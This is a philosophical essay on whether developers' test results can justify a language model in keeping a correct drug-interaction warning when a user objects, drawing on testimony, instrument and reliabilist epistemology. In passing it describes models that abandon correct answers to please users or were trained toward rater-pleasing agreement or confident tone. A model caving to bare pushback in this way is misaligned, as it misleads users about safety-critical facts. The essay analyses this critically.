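The speaker's reasons are an obvious candidate for what justifies the child's belief, but it might instead be justified because listening to parents is reliable, or because everyone has a presumptive right to believe what they hear. The comparison with memory gives more specific support to shared reasons. Someone who read a good study years ago and has forgotten it can still be justified in believing what it found, and the study plausibly still justifies her belief. If so, a reason can support a belief after the believer has lost access to it, and lack of access alone doesn't prevent someone else's reason from doing the same. The case doesn't show that someone else's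 reason can do so, though, since she once had this one herself.

### What a hearer does not inherit

Lackey objected in 1999 to the idea that speakers can pass on only knowledge they have. One of her examples is a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because she thinks it is her duty. Her pupils can learn from her that a species evolved from earlier ones, though she doesn't know this because she doesn't believe it. According to Peet and Pitcovski, Stephen Wright has replied that the teacher still has justification for what she teaches. She could be passing on that justification rather than knowledge.

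Peet and Pitcovski therefore direct their own objection at the transmission of justification. They imagine a patient who has one of two diseases. Doctors treat one by amputating an arm and the other by amputating a leg, and without treatment she will lose all her limbs. A respected doctor tells her that the arm should be amputated. Another doctor is waiting in the next room and could give a second opinion for free. It would plainly be irrational for her to go straight to surgery without getting that opinion.

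Now suppose that the first doctor has spent a year on the case and has overwhelming evidence. She has even more at stake than the patient, because the patient's father is a mob boss who will kill any doctor who recommends the wrong treatment. Her evidence is still good enough for her to recommend the amputation without consulting her colleague. But the patient doesn't know how much work the doctor has done, and it still seems irrational for the patient to skip the second opinion. If believing the doctor gave the patient all of the doctor's justification, the patient could skip it too.

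A defender of transmission might say that the patient inherits only part of the doctor's justification. Peet and Pitcovski reply that the defender must then explain which part, and that they can adjust the example so that the doctor would have kept quiet without all of her evidence. The defender might also say that the patient is permitted to go straight to surgery but is in no position to know that she is. They answer that if a companion made the decision for the patient without hearing the second doctor, the patient could rightly blame the companion for recklessness.

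The argument depends on the assumption that how justified someone is, together with her circumstances, determines what it is rational for her to do. Defenders of transmission could give up that assumption, but then it is harder to see why inheriting a justification would matter. It would matter little in a dispute, where the model has to decide what to do about the objection. For example, a model connected to a drug database can easily check its warning. Even if the developers had enough evidence to rely on the warning without a check, it would not follow that the model should skip the check when a user objects.

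Lackey thinks that the speaker must be reliable, but also that the hearer must have enough reason of her own for relying on the speaker not to be irrational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes her example of a person who finds what looks like a diary in English, dropped by an alien. The finder has no reason to doubt the diary, but also no reason to think that the aliens use these words as we do or that the diary is sincere. Lackey concludes that believing it would be unjustified, however reliable the alien is. Some philosophers do not share her intuition and think the finder may believe the diary until there is a reason not to. If Lackey is right, developers' reasons could supply much of a model's justification but not all of it.

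### Whether developers tell a model anything

A doctor's results reach his patient because he tells her something based on them. If developers only record a score of 95% and release the model, they have told it nothing. Its warning about simvastatin comes from pharmacology texts, so on Burge's or Schmitt's view the reasons that might support the warning belong to pharmacologists. Even that is generous, because a model blends its sources and doesn't simply preserve what each of them contained. Since the score contributes nothing to the warning, the tested copy is no better justified than the untested one, even if people can share reasons in the way Schmitt describes.

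The position is stronger if the developers tell the model something because of the score. Companies often place written instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of a conversation. Suppose the developers write there that the model is very reliable on drug interactions and should not withdraw an answer merely because a user rejects it, but leave out the figures. On an extension of Schmitt's view, the test results would then be the model's grounds for treating itself as reliable, just as a throat swab can be a patient's grounds for believing that she has an infection. They would also be the right kind of grounds, since they come from outside the dispute. A philosopher who thinks the model needs the evidence itself would object that the model has only the developers' word.

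If developers instead act on the score by training the model to hold firm against bare objections, they give it a habit without telling it anything about its reliability. Parents do something similar when they teach a toddler to keep away from the stove before she can understand why. The parents' reasons show that the habit is good and that they were right to teach it. It is less clear that the reasons are also the toddler's, because nobody has given her anything to believe. The comparison with memory does not help much here, since neither the toddler nor the model has forgotten a reason they once had.

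### Referring a challenge back to the speaker

Telling someone something also affects who must defend it. In an example from Boyd's *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces* (2022), a man tells you who won last night's baseball game, and you repeat it to someone who doubts it. You can say that he told you so and leave him to answer the challenge, which philosophers call passing the epistemic buck. Boyd contrasts this with a case where an artist fills a park with convincing holograms of cherry blossom. You can blame the artist for creating the conditions in which you came to believe the trees were in bloom, but the artist hasn't done shoddy thinking on your behalf, as a careless informant has.

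In 2006 Goldberg traced this right to the difference between relying on a rational agent and on an instrument. When we rely on another person's word, we rely on her having met her responsibilities as a thinker. He argued that the right is what makes testimonial justification distinctive, and that it is a last resort, open only to hearers who have already justified their reliance on the speaker. In *Lackey and Sosa, "The Epistemology of Testimony"*, a review of the book containing Goldberg's paper, Faulkner (2007) asks how running out of arguments could change the nature of a belief's justification. This is a good objection to Goldberg's claim about what makes testimony distinctive, but hearers may still have the right. Under Goldberg's restriction, a model with no reason to rely on its developers would not have it.

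In *The epistemic significance of address*, McMyler (2013) instead restricts the right to the people the speaker addressed. If a doctor warns a patient about simvastatin and a visitor overhears, the visitor may believe the warning too, but cannot pass responsibility for justifying that belief back to the doctor. McMyler acknowledges that most epistemologists see no such difference between the two listeners. On his view, a model could not refer a user's challenge back to the pharmacologists whose texts it learned from, because they were writing for other readers.

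The system prompt looks more promising, since the developers wrote it for the model. But McMyler's 2011 book requires more than words addressed to the hearer. *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, Hinchman's review of that book, explains that the speaker must take responsibility for the claim and the hearer must acknowledge this. Even if developers are sincere in what they write in a prompt, it is doubtful that they thereby accept an obligation to the model, as opposed to its users, to defend what they wrote. It is also open to dispute whether a model can acknowledge such an obligation. During training, software only adjusts the model's weights, so the developers do not seem to address the model at all.

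Other accounts are more permissive. Boyd describes one on which anyone who receives an assertion acquires the right, whether or not the speaker had that person in mind. Boyd's own proposal, which concerns places such as social media, gives some of the responsibility to the community that vets what its members post, because readers can reasonably expect vetted information to meet certain standards. Vetting fits developers' testing better than telling does, since testers also vet answers they didn't write. However, the reader is the one with the expectation, so if the proposal extends to chat assistants, it gives the user a right against the developers but gives the model none.

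Being able to refer a challenge to someone else also doesn't make a belief more likely to be true. Hinchman points out that McMyler eventually has to add that the speaker must be competent and reliable, and that this condition alone then seems to connect the testimony with the truth. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, makes a similar objection to theories on which a speaker justifies a hearer by giving an assurance. An assurance may give the hearer a practical reason to trust the speaker, as accepting a promise does, but Schmitt denies that this is enough for an epistemic reason to believe what the speaker says. If the developers undertake to answer every challenge to the model's medical advice but their tests are worthless, being able to refer critics to them gives the model no better warrant for its answers.

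### Answering the user

Suppose the developers have told the model about the test, and the user asks why he should believe its warning. The model replies that its developers tested it on drug interactions and that it did very well. (If it had not been told about the test, it would be guessing from what companies usually do.) The reply addresses whether the model is reliable, which may be the most useful thing for a user who knows no pharmacology to learn. If he has good reason to trust the developers, the reply gives him a reason to accept the warning.

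Citing the developers' evaluations doesn't explain to a user why two drugs are dangerous together. The model could use the same reply to defend any of its answers about drug interactions, including the wrong ones. The reply also doesn't help if the user says he took both drugs last year and felt fine. He needs to hear how the drugs interact, and that a combination can be dangerous even though many people take it without harm.

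These two kinds of question also require different sources. The developers can explain how they chose the test questions and marked the answers. But their evidence is about the model, so they may not know how an antibiotic can affect a cholesterol drug. If the user asks about that, the model should refer him to a pharmacology reference.

Lackey's work on assertion suggests that a reply about the test would often be inadequate by itself. In one of her examples, a cancer specialist has a day off when a patient's scans arrive. A competent colleague reads them and tells her only that the patient has pancreatic cancer. The specialist then gives the patient this diagnosis. Lackey accepts that the specialist knows the diagnosis, but thinks she is not in a position to assert it outright. Her knowledge is second-hand, because it comes entirely from her colleague, and isolated, because she knows nothing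 else relevant about the diagnosis. A patient can reasonably expect his specialist to explain such a diagnosis, and this specialist can't do so.

Peet and Pitcovski think that isolated second-hand knowledge is a problem only where people expect first-hand knowledge. Nobody minds if a receptionist passes on a doctor's message. It is not obvious what users expect of a chat assistant, but one that gives medical warnings in its own voice is closer to a specialist than to a receptionist. A user could fairly complain if the assistant's only defence of its warning was that it had done well in a test.

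The simvastatin model can say more than that, because it can describe what clarithromycin does to simvastatin. Only its claim about its own reliability is isolated and second-hand. If the user asks how many test questions involved antibiotics, or who decided which answers were correct, a model that has only the developers' verdict can't answer. It would do better to report that its developers found it reliable than to assert that it is, because the report shows where the claim came from and who could defend it.

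Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, would give less weight to the model's explanation. Hila argues that language models reliably pass on information that other people have justified, but have no reflective justification for it themselves. Reflective justification requires access to good reasons for a belief. People who can't assess a claim directly can still meet a version of this requirement by consistently assessing how reliable their sources are. Hila's wider theory, collective epistemology, concerns how warrant is spread across groups of people. On this theory, a healthy group needs both reliable channels of information and members who understand why the information is true. Hila worries that people who get correct answers from a model will stop trying to understand them.

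On this account the model resembles Lackey's schoolteacher, who can pass on what others have established without believing it. The developers' testing is a good example of assessing a source. Because the developers do the assessing, it improves their reflective position, and perhaps that of users who look at the results, but not the model's. A model that answered every challenge by citing its score would also encourage the habit that worries Hila, because it would give users a reason to accept its answers without understanding them.

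However, Hila may underestimate what a model can do with a reason. Suppose the user asks whether pravastatin would be a better choice, and the model answers that it probably would, because the body relies much less on the same enzyme to clear it. The model has then used its explanation to answer a different question, which is at least part of having access to a reason. Such an explanation might persuade the user and end the dispute. If he still disagrees, Independence requires the model to have a reason from outside the dispute as well.

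## The model as an instrument whose designers answer for it

A parent who takes her child's temperature and reads 39.2°C is justified in believing that the child has a fever. The thermometer has no beliefs, so the question of justification doesn't apply to it. If it reads two degrees too high, the parent's complaint is with the manufacturer. One could treat a language model the same way. A user who relies on its warning that simvastatin is dangerous with clarithromycin needs to be justified in doing so, and the developers answer for how reliable such warnings are.

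This position gives developers' test results an obvious purpose. Manufacturers check thermometers against a standard for the sake of the people who will read them, and developers could say they evaluate models for the sake of the people who will use them. Nobody has to show that the results are part of the process behind the model's warning, or that the developers have passed them on to the model.

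### What people may expect of an instrument

In *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), Goldberg still separates relying on instruments from relying on speakers, but argues that relying on an instrument can also involve a kind of epistemic dependence. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed and made it.

Social practices connect the two groups. People design, sell and use thermometers under shared norms, which entitle a user to expect that a thermometer is reliable and that she can interpret what it shows. She may hold the makers to these norms, so her expectation is more than a prediction about what they will do. She doesn't need to test the thermometer herself, because she can infer from her general familiarity with such practices that the makers have probably followed the norms.

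Suppose they haven't, and a careless factory has shipped a batch that reads two degrees high. The parent has done nothing wrong. But on Goldberg's account her belief about the fever is not justified, because the error reflects an expectation that she was entitled to have and that the makers failed to meet. If the thermometer fails in a way that she could not have expected anyone to prevent, her belief may be false and still justified. (Goldberg would treat a stopped clock similarly if there is a practice of checking clocks.)

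Goldberg wrote this account before language models powered chat assistants. If it extends to them, the developers' conduct can affect whether a user is justified in accepting the warning about simvastatin, even if he knows nothing about that conduct. It is less clear that testing matters for its own sake, because an untested copy of a good model is as reliable as a tested one and so seems to meet the norm. People arguably expect more than good luck from a company whose product gives medical warnings, and a company that ran no tests has not met that expectation. But Goldberg's remarks about lost justification concern instruments that turned out to be unreliable, and the untested copy is reliable.

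It is also unclear how far the relevant practice has developed. Medical thermometers have long been in use, and buyers know roughly what to expect of them. Chat assistants are new and often come with a notice that their answers may be wrong. Such a notice probably lowers what users may expect, but not to nothing, especially if the company also advertises how well its model does on medical questions.

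The requirement that users can interpret an instrument also applies to its firmness. The user can easily understand the warning but may not know how to interpret the model's repeating it after he has objected. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg whoever steps on it is steady, but its steadiness is no evidence that the reading is right. Suppose the model keeps 90% of its correct answers under challenge and also 90% of its mistaken ones. Then its keeping this answer gives the user no new information. If it keeps 90% of its correct answers but only 30% of its mistaken ones, and users challenge both equally often, a model that starts out 95% accurate will be right about 98% of the time when it holds firm. Goldberg adds that users may expect to hear about innovations that affect how they use an instrument. A company that makes its model much firmer should presumably tell them, because the change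 affects how strongly a repeated answer should count as evidence.

Other philosophers require more of the user. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, describes Keith Lehrer's view that someone who learns from an instrument must accept that it is trustworthy and be able to defend its reading against objections. Ernest Sosa thinks people need a rational basis for relying on instruments, though not on their own senses, and that they build this basis by using an instrument successfully. A chat assistant's user would find that difficult, because he seldom learns whether a warning about two drugs was correct. Published test results could supply some of the track record that he can't collect himself.

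### Warrant from a good design

Alvin Plantinga's theory of warrant provides a different basis for the comparison with instruments. In his 1993 book *Warrant and Proper Function*, warrant is whatever one must add to a true belief to turn it into knowledge. A belief has it, roughly, if it meets four conditions:

- The faculties that produced the belief were working properly, according to their design plan.
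- They were working in the kind of environment that the plan is meant for.
- The part of the plan that governs such beliefs is aimed at truth.
- The plan is a good one, so beliefs formed in this way and in such an environment are very likely to be true.

A seriously ill patient may be more confident of recovery than the statistics support. Her mind may be working properly, but her confidence lacks warrant because it helps her survive and isn't aimed at truth. Plantinga also imagines a traveller to a planet where invisible elephants give off radiation that makes people believe a trumpet is sounding. The traveller's faculties are working properly, but they aren't suited to that environment. His belief lacks warrant even if a trumpet happens to be playing out of earshot.

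The idea that people have a design plan is controversial. Plantinga thinks that God designed human faculties, while others have tried to explain proper function through evolution. Critics object that, under the theory, an exact copy of a person formed by chance would have no design plan and so, implausibly, no warranted beliefs. A language model has designers, so this part of the theory fits models better than people, although Plantinga did not apply the theory to models.

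In later work he explained defeaters in similar terms. Roughly, a new belief defeats an old one if someone whose faculties were working properly, according to a design plan aimed at truth, would respond by giving up the old belief or holding it less firmly. If this extends to models, whether an objection is a defeater depends partly on how the developers designed the model to respond to it. Suppose they designed it to keep well-supported answers when a user objects without giving a reason, and this usually leaves it with true answers. Then a model that keeps its warning about simvastatin after such an objection is working properly, and the objection is not a defeater.

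The condition about truth is hard to meet because developers may want accurate answers but reward the model in training for answers that people like. Like the optimistic patient, a model that gives way because agreement earned it higher ratings may be working as its training shaped it to, but that part of its design plan is not aimed at truth. The same is true of a model that holds firm because raters preferred a confident tone. One could reply that the design plan is what the developers intended, not what the training rewarded. These might often differ in a trained model, though they rarely do in a thermometer.

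Under the environment condition, developers must say what kinds of conversation they designed the model for, and the dispute must be one of them. A model built to answer single questions from doctors may be outside its intended environment when a patient has been arguing with it for an hour.

If a model has beliefs and meets all four conditions, Plantinga's theory implies that its beliefs have warrant, whether or not it can see its test results. This is a much stronger claim than that the model is like a thermometer. If the model has no beliefs, only the user's belief can have warrant, and the model is a well-made instrument for forming it. In both cases, the developers' test results are only evidence that the design plan is good.

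### An instrument that replies

Unlike a parent who doubts a thermometer, a user who doubts the model can argue with it. The model may give reasons, concede a point or apologise. If these replies are assertions, the model looks more like a speaker, and we normally expect speakers to defend what they assert.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. The outputs of a model that has been through only the main stage of training don't have this function. Further training for correctness may change that, but people still can't sanction the model. Their explanation, which Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, concerns two older chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. People can trust such a system less and give it negative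 feedback, but this isn't bad for the system, because it has no interests of its own. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can make assertions through AI systems. A company might therefore be asserting something through its model, which would fit the view that the company answers for the model.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) similarly conclude in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can produce the words of an apology, but that these words can't do what a sincere human apology does. On the instrument view, then, if the model withdraws its warning and apologizes for the mistake, the user should treat this as a changed reading rather than an admission from someone who has thought again. The user needs to know how often such changes are improvements.

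Freiman agrees that models do not testify. On the usual view, someone who testifies must intend to do so, be responsible for what she says and be the kind of thing one can trust. Fricker describes automated announcements at railway stations as fake testimony. But Freiman also thinks that models don't fit traditional accounts of instruments. When someone looks at the green light on a phone charger, philosophers ask whether the light is reliable and whether she can see it properly, whereas a chat assistant produces a sentence and the user comes to believe what it says. Freiman therefore proposes a new category, technology-based belief, for what people learn in ordinary language from a source that isn't human. The category seems apt, but it doesn't explain when such a belief is justified. A defender of the instrument view could accept the category and apply Goldberg's norms to it.

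Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots really speak. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats their speech as a kind of make-believe, and suggests that this helps connect the study of chatbots with the epistemology of scientific instruments. *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* (Marsili) traces much of the dispute to different views of what assertion requires, and argues that models satisfy these views to different degrees. The instrument view depends only on whether the model owes the user a defence of its warning, and a model could assert in some undemanding sense without owing one.

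A more troublesome difference from a thermometer is that a user's objection becomes part of the model's input, so telling the model that it is wrong can change its answer. An instrument that drifted towards whatever its user wanted to see would be defective, which is a good argument for firmness. However, the user's reply may also contain information that should change the answer. The model should reconsider its warning if he says that he misread the label and isn't taking simvastatin at all, but not if he merely says that the warning is wrong.

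The developers therefore have to build a model that can tell whether a user has given a reason or is merely pushing back, which no thermometer manufacturer has to do. A model that does this well is doing something very like weighing reasons, so it seems less natural to say that its response needs no justification.

### What the designers can answer for

Dixon (2025), in *Towards informational social epistemology*, objects to Goldberg's view that responsibility for a technology rests with its designers and manufacturers, not the technology. Dixon thinks search engines and other technologies affect what people know in ways that justify holding the technologies accountable. He relies on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could be accountable for its actions without being responsible or blameworthy for them. HAL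 would need a mental life and intentions to be responsible. A magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall isn't an agent even in the weaker sense that accountability requires.

In practice, Dixon's accountability mostly means that people should evaluate what a technology produces and improve it where necessary. The designers are usually the ones who can do that. In discussing the objection that these technologies are only tools, he calls them "extensions of human-designed systems", which is close to Goldberg's view. His proposal lets us fault a model's answer without finding that anyone was careless, but it gives the model no obligation to defend the answer and no reason to keep it.

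Löhr doubts that companies can answer for everything their chatbots say. He imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner after the sale. He thinks Amazon must answer for the assistant if it makes racist remarks, or if someone orders chocolate and gets socks. But if it wrongly says that the sun is shining, he thinks it is inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible, since Amazon sold it as a product that was still learning and can't control each remark. Someone who tells you something false normally owes you an excuse or an apology, but here nobody seems to. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He would rather broaden our notion of responsibility to include chatbots than conclude that they don't speak.

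Much of Löhr's argument depends on the assistant learning after it is sold. The simvastatin model, however, finished training in March, so its developers could test the version they would release. They still could not predict every answer, but thermometer manufacturers don't answer for each reading either, only for readings falling within a stated margin. Developers could similarly answer for how often their model keeps correct answers under challenge and how often it keeps mistaken ones. That may not satisfy a user who acted on one of the mistakes, and to this extent the gap Löhr describes remains.

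Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a more basic difficulty. Scientists often use instruments they don't understand and trust the people who built them, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers. According to Koskinen, most philosophers of science would accept this as long as somebody understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. But many AI systems perform computations too fast and complex for humans to follow, so nobody can fully understand how they reach their results. Koskinen concludes that no one can take "full, informed responsibility" for such a system.

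One of her examples is a printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that looks to a person like a small, round jumble of colours. Image classifiers tend to label a picture containing the patch as a toaster, whatever else is in it, and it isn't entirely clear why.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on a simulation they can't see into if there are good grounds for thinking its results reliable. Their grounds include validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a history of successes and failures, which is much the same evidence that developers collect about an AI model. Koskinen agrees that this describes how scientists work, but objects that it covers only reliance and omits the trust in responsible people that scientific collaboration depends on.

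But people can take responsibility for something without understanding how it works. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieves pain, yet its manufacturers could still answer for their claims about its effects. Developers can similarly answer for a model's tested performance. Koskinen's argument still limits how much they can promise, because people who don't understand a system may not know which failures to test for.

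Koskinen also notes that instruments can have value judgments built into them, and that users need to be able to trust whoever made those judgments. Some may arise in training without anyone choosing them, but developers can decide how firm to make a model. A firmer model tends to keep more of both its correct and its mistaken warnings. Dropping a correct warning about simvastatin could lead to serious injury, while keeping a mistaken one might only send the user back to his pharmacist. Developers who accept some unnecessary warnings to avoid such injuries can explain and defend that choice, even if they can't follow the computations that implement it.

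### Answers that could easily have been wrong

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts part of the comparison with instruments. He thinks that generative AI doesn't understand what it produces and so can't believe it or lie about it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. A device can disappoint us, but it can't betray our trust as a person can. He grants that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that it is usually right, but argues that this isn't enough to make it trustworthy, even as a device.

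To be trustworthy, Pritchard says, a device must also be safe, meaning that it could not easily fail. Nobody should trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He thinks knowledge requires safety too. Someone who believes, because of the long odds, that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, since she would have won if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. She can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers. Pritchard thinks generative AI gives true answers by default but can easily give false ones, so a user doesn't know something if her only reason for believing it is that the AI said so.

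A score of 95% measures how often the model was right but doesn't show whether it is unsafe, meaning that it could easily have been wrong. A source that is unsafe overall may still be safe on a particular subject. Because so many references describe the simvastatin interaction, the model might give the same warning however the user words the question, while its answers about a rarer drug might change with the wording. Developers can look for this instability by rewording their test questions. Even if Pritchard is right about generative AI in general, it doesn't follow that this warning was unsafe.

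Pritchard bases some of his evidence on the fact that AI usually withdraws a false answer as soon as a user points out the error. He infers that the AI was neither confused nor deceiving anyone, since a deceiver would have stuck to the story. He thinks the behavior shows "epistemic indifference", Johan Fredrikzon's term for a lack of concern with the truth. This inference is weak, because a person who has honestly misremembered may also give way as soon as somebody corrects her. It would be better evidence of indifference if the AI gave up correct answers just as readily, as some older models did when users asked whether they were sure. A model that never backs down is as indifferent as one that always does, but a model that keeps its correct answers and withdraws its mistaken ones doesn't show this symptom.

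Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI if they check its answers and have independent support for them. He also describes a slapdash tax adviser whom a client can sensibly rely on, without trusting him, because the adviser's boss regularly audits his work. Evaluations are audits of a sort, and they may make it reasonable to rely on a model that nobody should trust. But the developers tested the simvastatin model in April, before it answered this user in May, and nobody audited that answer.

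### Who is justified when the model holds firm

On the instrument view, calling the model's firmness justified is a claim about its developers and users, so the model itself doesn't have to be a justified believer. The developers were justified in designing it to keep its answer if they had good evidence that doing so, in conversations like this one, usually leaves users with the truth. The user is justified in relying on the warning if he is entitled to expect a reliable instrument and the developers have met that expectation.

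A model that has no beliefs is not a party to the disagreement, so it has no reasoning to set aside under Christensen's Independence principle. The developers decided how it should respond to bare objections before this user made one, using evidence from outside the dispute. The principle does apply to the user, because he has a view of his own, so he should not dismiss the warning merely because he thinks it is false.

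He is roughly in the position of someone who feels well but whose thermometer reads 39.2°C. Taking his temperature again with the same thermometer would help a little, but using a different one would help more, since a faulty thermometer is likely to be wrong in the same way twice. Likewise, he may learn little if the model repeats its warning, and he would learn more by looking up the two drugs in a reference work. A model designed as a good instrument would direct him to one without changing its answer.

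However, the user in the dispute has rejected the warning, and though he is entitled to rely on it, he isn't obliged to. The developers can design the model not to withdraw a correct warning just because he dislikes it, and they can answer for that decision if it turns out badly. The instrument view implies that the model had no reasons for keeping its answer and didn't need any, but someone who thinks that the model itself weighs the user's objection, and can do so well or badly, will want to know what its reasons were.

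## The view that the model needs the evidence itself

When the user says that the warning about simvastatin is wrong, the model can draw only on what he has written, its instructions, what it learned in training and whatever it can look up. Someone who thinks the model needs access to the evidence would conclude that a test score in the company's files, which the model can't see, doesn't justify it in holding firm, however good the test was.

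### Reasons that can guide a response

Suppose the user also asks whether his cat can have paracetamol. The model correctly answers that paracetamol is poisonous to cats, and he again says, without giving a reason, that this is wrong. The developers tested the model on drug interactions but never on veterinary medicine. If test results that the model hasn't seen can justify it in holding firm, it has a justification in the dispute about simvastatin that it lacks in the dispute about the cat. But the model doesn't know which topics its developers tested, so it can't follow the advice to be firmer on those. As far as it can tell, the two disputes are alike, so any advice it could act on would have to be the same for both.

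This resembles an old objection to process reliabilism, the new evil demon problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In it, a demon gives people experiences exactly like ours, but everything they seem to see is false. Their perception is unreliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that their beliefs are unjustified. Yet many philosophers think these people are as justified as we are, since they have the same experiences to go on. If justification depends that heavily on how things seem to the believer, the model should be equally justified in both disputes.

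Timothy Williamson has suggested that a person's evidence is whatever she knows, which would mean that the demon's victims have less evidence than we do. One could similarly say that the model has better evidence about simvastatin than about the cat, if it knows the first fact but not the second. But the user disputes whether the model knows that the drugs interact, so this doesn't give the model a reason independent of the dispute.

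A better reply to the argument about advice is that developers can train the model to be firmer on tested topics. The model can then act in line with the test results without having access to them.

Such a habit may continue when the reason for it no longer applies. Suppose the user mentions that the patient is a small child, and the developers tested the model only on questions about adults. A model that can consult a description of the test can give its score less weight for this patient, while a model that has only the habit will adjust only if its training happened to cover such cases. This seems the best reason to give the model the evidence, because users will raise points that the developers did not foresee.

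### Truetemp

BonJour's clairvoyant Norman is an imperfect comparison for the model, because nobody has checked Norman's record. Keith Lehrer described a closer case in his 1990 book *Theory of Knowledge*. A surgeon implants a tiny device in the head of a man called Mr. Truetemp, who has no idea it is there. The device measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the result. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts these thoughts without ever checking a thermometer. At one moment he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees.

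Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though a reliable process produced his belief. The surgeon, who invented the device, presumably has good evidence that it works, while Truetemp has none. The surgeon is in much the same position as a model's developers, though Lehrer was not writing about language models.

The example becomes more persuasive if somebody disagrees. Suppose a visitor tells Truetemp that it can't be more than 95 degrees. He can only reply that he thinks it is 104. If he dismisses her opinion, he will be right about the temperature, but he would have dismissed it just as readily if the surgeon had fitted a faulty device. It would be odd to say that the records in the surgeon's office justify him in dismissing it.

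Truetemp's belief may be unjustified for another reason. Jack Lyons, whom the encyclopedia also covers, proposes that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a "primal system". Such a system, like vision, develops through both learning and innate constraints, and the person can't observe any reasoning behind its results. Lyons thinks Norman's belief seems unjustified because readers tend to assume that Norman acquired his power suddenly, perhaps from radioactive waste. Truetemp's device would not count as a primal system either, because a surgeon implanted it.

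Lyons doesn't discuss language models, but they might do better than Truetemp on his account. A model acquires its abilities through training, which is a kind of learning, and its design constrains what it can learn. If that satisfies Lyons's condition, Truetemp's belief could be unjustified for a reason that doesn't apply to the model. But the condition concerns only prima facie justification, which further evidence can defeat, so it doesn't establish that either Truetemp or the model may ignore an objection.

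### What people say about the case

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Nichols and Stich tested whether it matters if other people approve of the change to someone's brain. They gave students at Rutgers University three versions of the case and asked whether the man in the story really knows the temperature or only believes it. In one, a falling rock rewires a man's brain so that he is always right about the temperature. In another, well-meaning scientists sent by the elders of his community do the rewiring. In the third, a radioactive meteor changes the brains of everyone on an island in the same way. None of the people in these stories is aware of the change.

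The researchers expected students of East Asian descent to care more about the community than students of European descent, whom they call Western. These are the numbers who said that the man really knows:

| Version | Western students | East Asian students |
|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | 61 of 189 (32%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Scientists sent by the elders | 77 of 217 (35%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Everyone on the island | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 31 (32%) |

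The two groups differed significantly only over the falling rock, but this doesn't show that the elders' approval made anyone more willing to say that the man knows. From the falling rock version to the elders' version, the share who said so hardly changed among the Western students and rose from three people to five among the East Asian students. The elders' version comes closest to the position of a model whose developers approve of how it works, and about two thirds of the students who read it still denied that the man knows.

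Later attempts to repeat the falling-rock result found no significant difference between the groups. In one sample, 16% of 31 East Asian participants and 24% of 29 Western participants said the man knows, and in another the figures were 28% of 36 and 29% of 75. The samples were small, so if the original difference was real, they had only roughly a 42% and a 60% chance of detecting it. The studies also left out the elders' version, so they didn't test whether approval matters.

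Swain and colleagues reported in 2008 that people were less willing to say that the man knows if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) describes failed attempts to replicate this effect. Larger experiments since then have mostly failed to find it too, but they raise a different problem for arguments that rely on Truetemp, because many people in them disagreed with Lehrer's verdict. In one experiment, researchers asked 185 people a yes-or-no question about the falling-rock version, and 39% said that the man knows the temperature. In a separate experiment, another 185 people read Lehrer's own story about the surgeon, and 61% said so. Because these were separate experiments, the wording may not explain the whole gap.

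All these surveys asked about knowledge, and none described anyone disagreeing with Truetemp. A person could accept that Truetemp knows the temperature and still think he should look at a thermometer when a visitor objects. So the surveys weaken the Truetemp case as an argument against reliabilism in general, but they don't settle whether someone without access to the evidence may hold firm.

### Children and people who use instruments

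Philosophers often reply that requiring access to the evidence would rule out too many ordinary beliefs, such as those of young children and those people form by reading thermometers. If these beliefs can be warranted, it seems unfair to demand more of a model.

This is a good reply as long as nobody disagrees. But suppose a four-year-old has learned from her father that whales are not fish, and a boy at nursery tells her that they are. She might answer that her father told her. That is a simple reason, but she can use it. For example, she might become less sure if she found out that he had been joking. A younger child who has forgotten where she learned it can only repeat that whales are not fish. Her belief still came from a reliable source, and nobody would blame her for keeping it, but it is much harder to say what would justify her in giving the boy's opinion no weight.

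Adults can usually say more in support of the instruments they rely on. If a visitor doubts that a child has a fever, the parent can point out that the thermometer came from a pharmacy, that it was right last time and that the child feels hot. She may not have thought of any of this before the visitor spoke. Even Goldberg's account assumes that people have some general familiarity with how instruments are made and sold. So instrument users can have warrant without having studied the instrument, but they generally have reasons available when they hold firm.

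Someone who rejects the access requirement could say that a stranger's bare objection is too weak to need an answer. If a parrot says that whales are fish, a child doesn't need a reason to ignore it. But users are sometimes right, and the model can't dismiss an objection as weak without some idea of how often such objections are correct. That is again evidence about track records, and if only the developers have it, the model still lacks the evidence it needs to dismiss the objection.

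The access requirement also needs a limit. A model that consults its score relies on its own ability to read and apply it, just as everyone relies on some abilities they haven't checked. If the model needed evidence that this ability was reliable, it would have to rely on a further ability to assess that evidence, and so on without end. The requirement is therefore more plausible if the model must have at least one usable reason from outside the dispute, but doesn't need evidence that it is good at using that reason.

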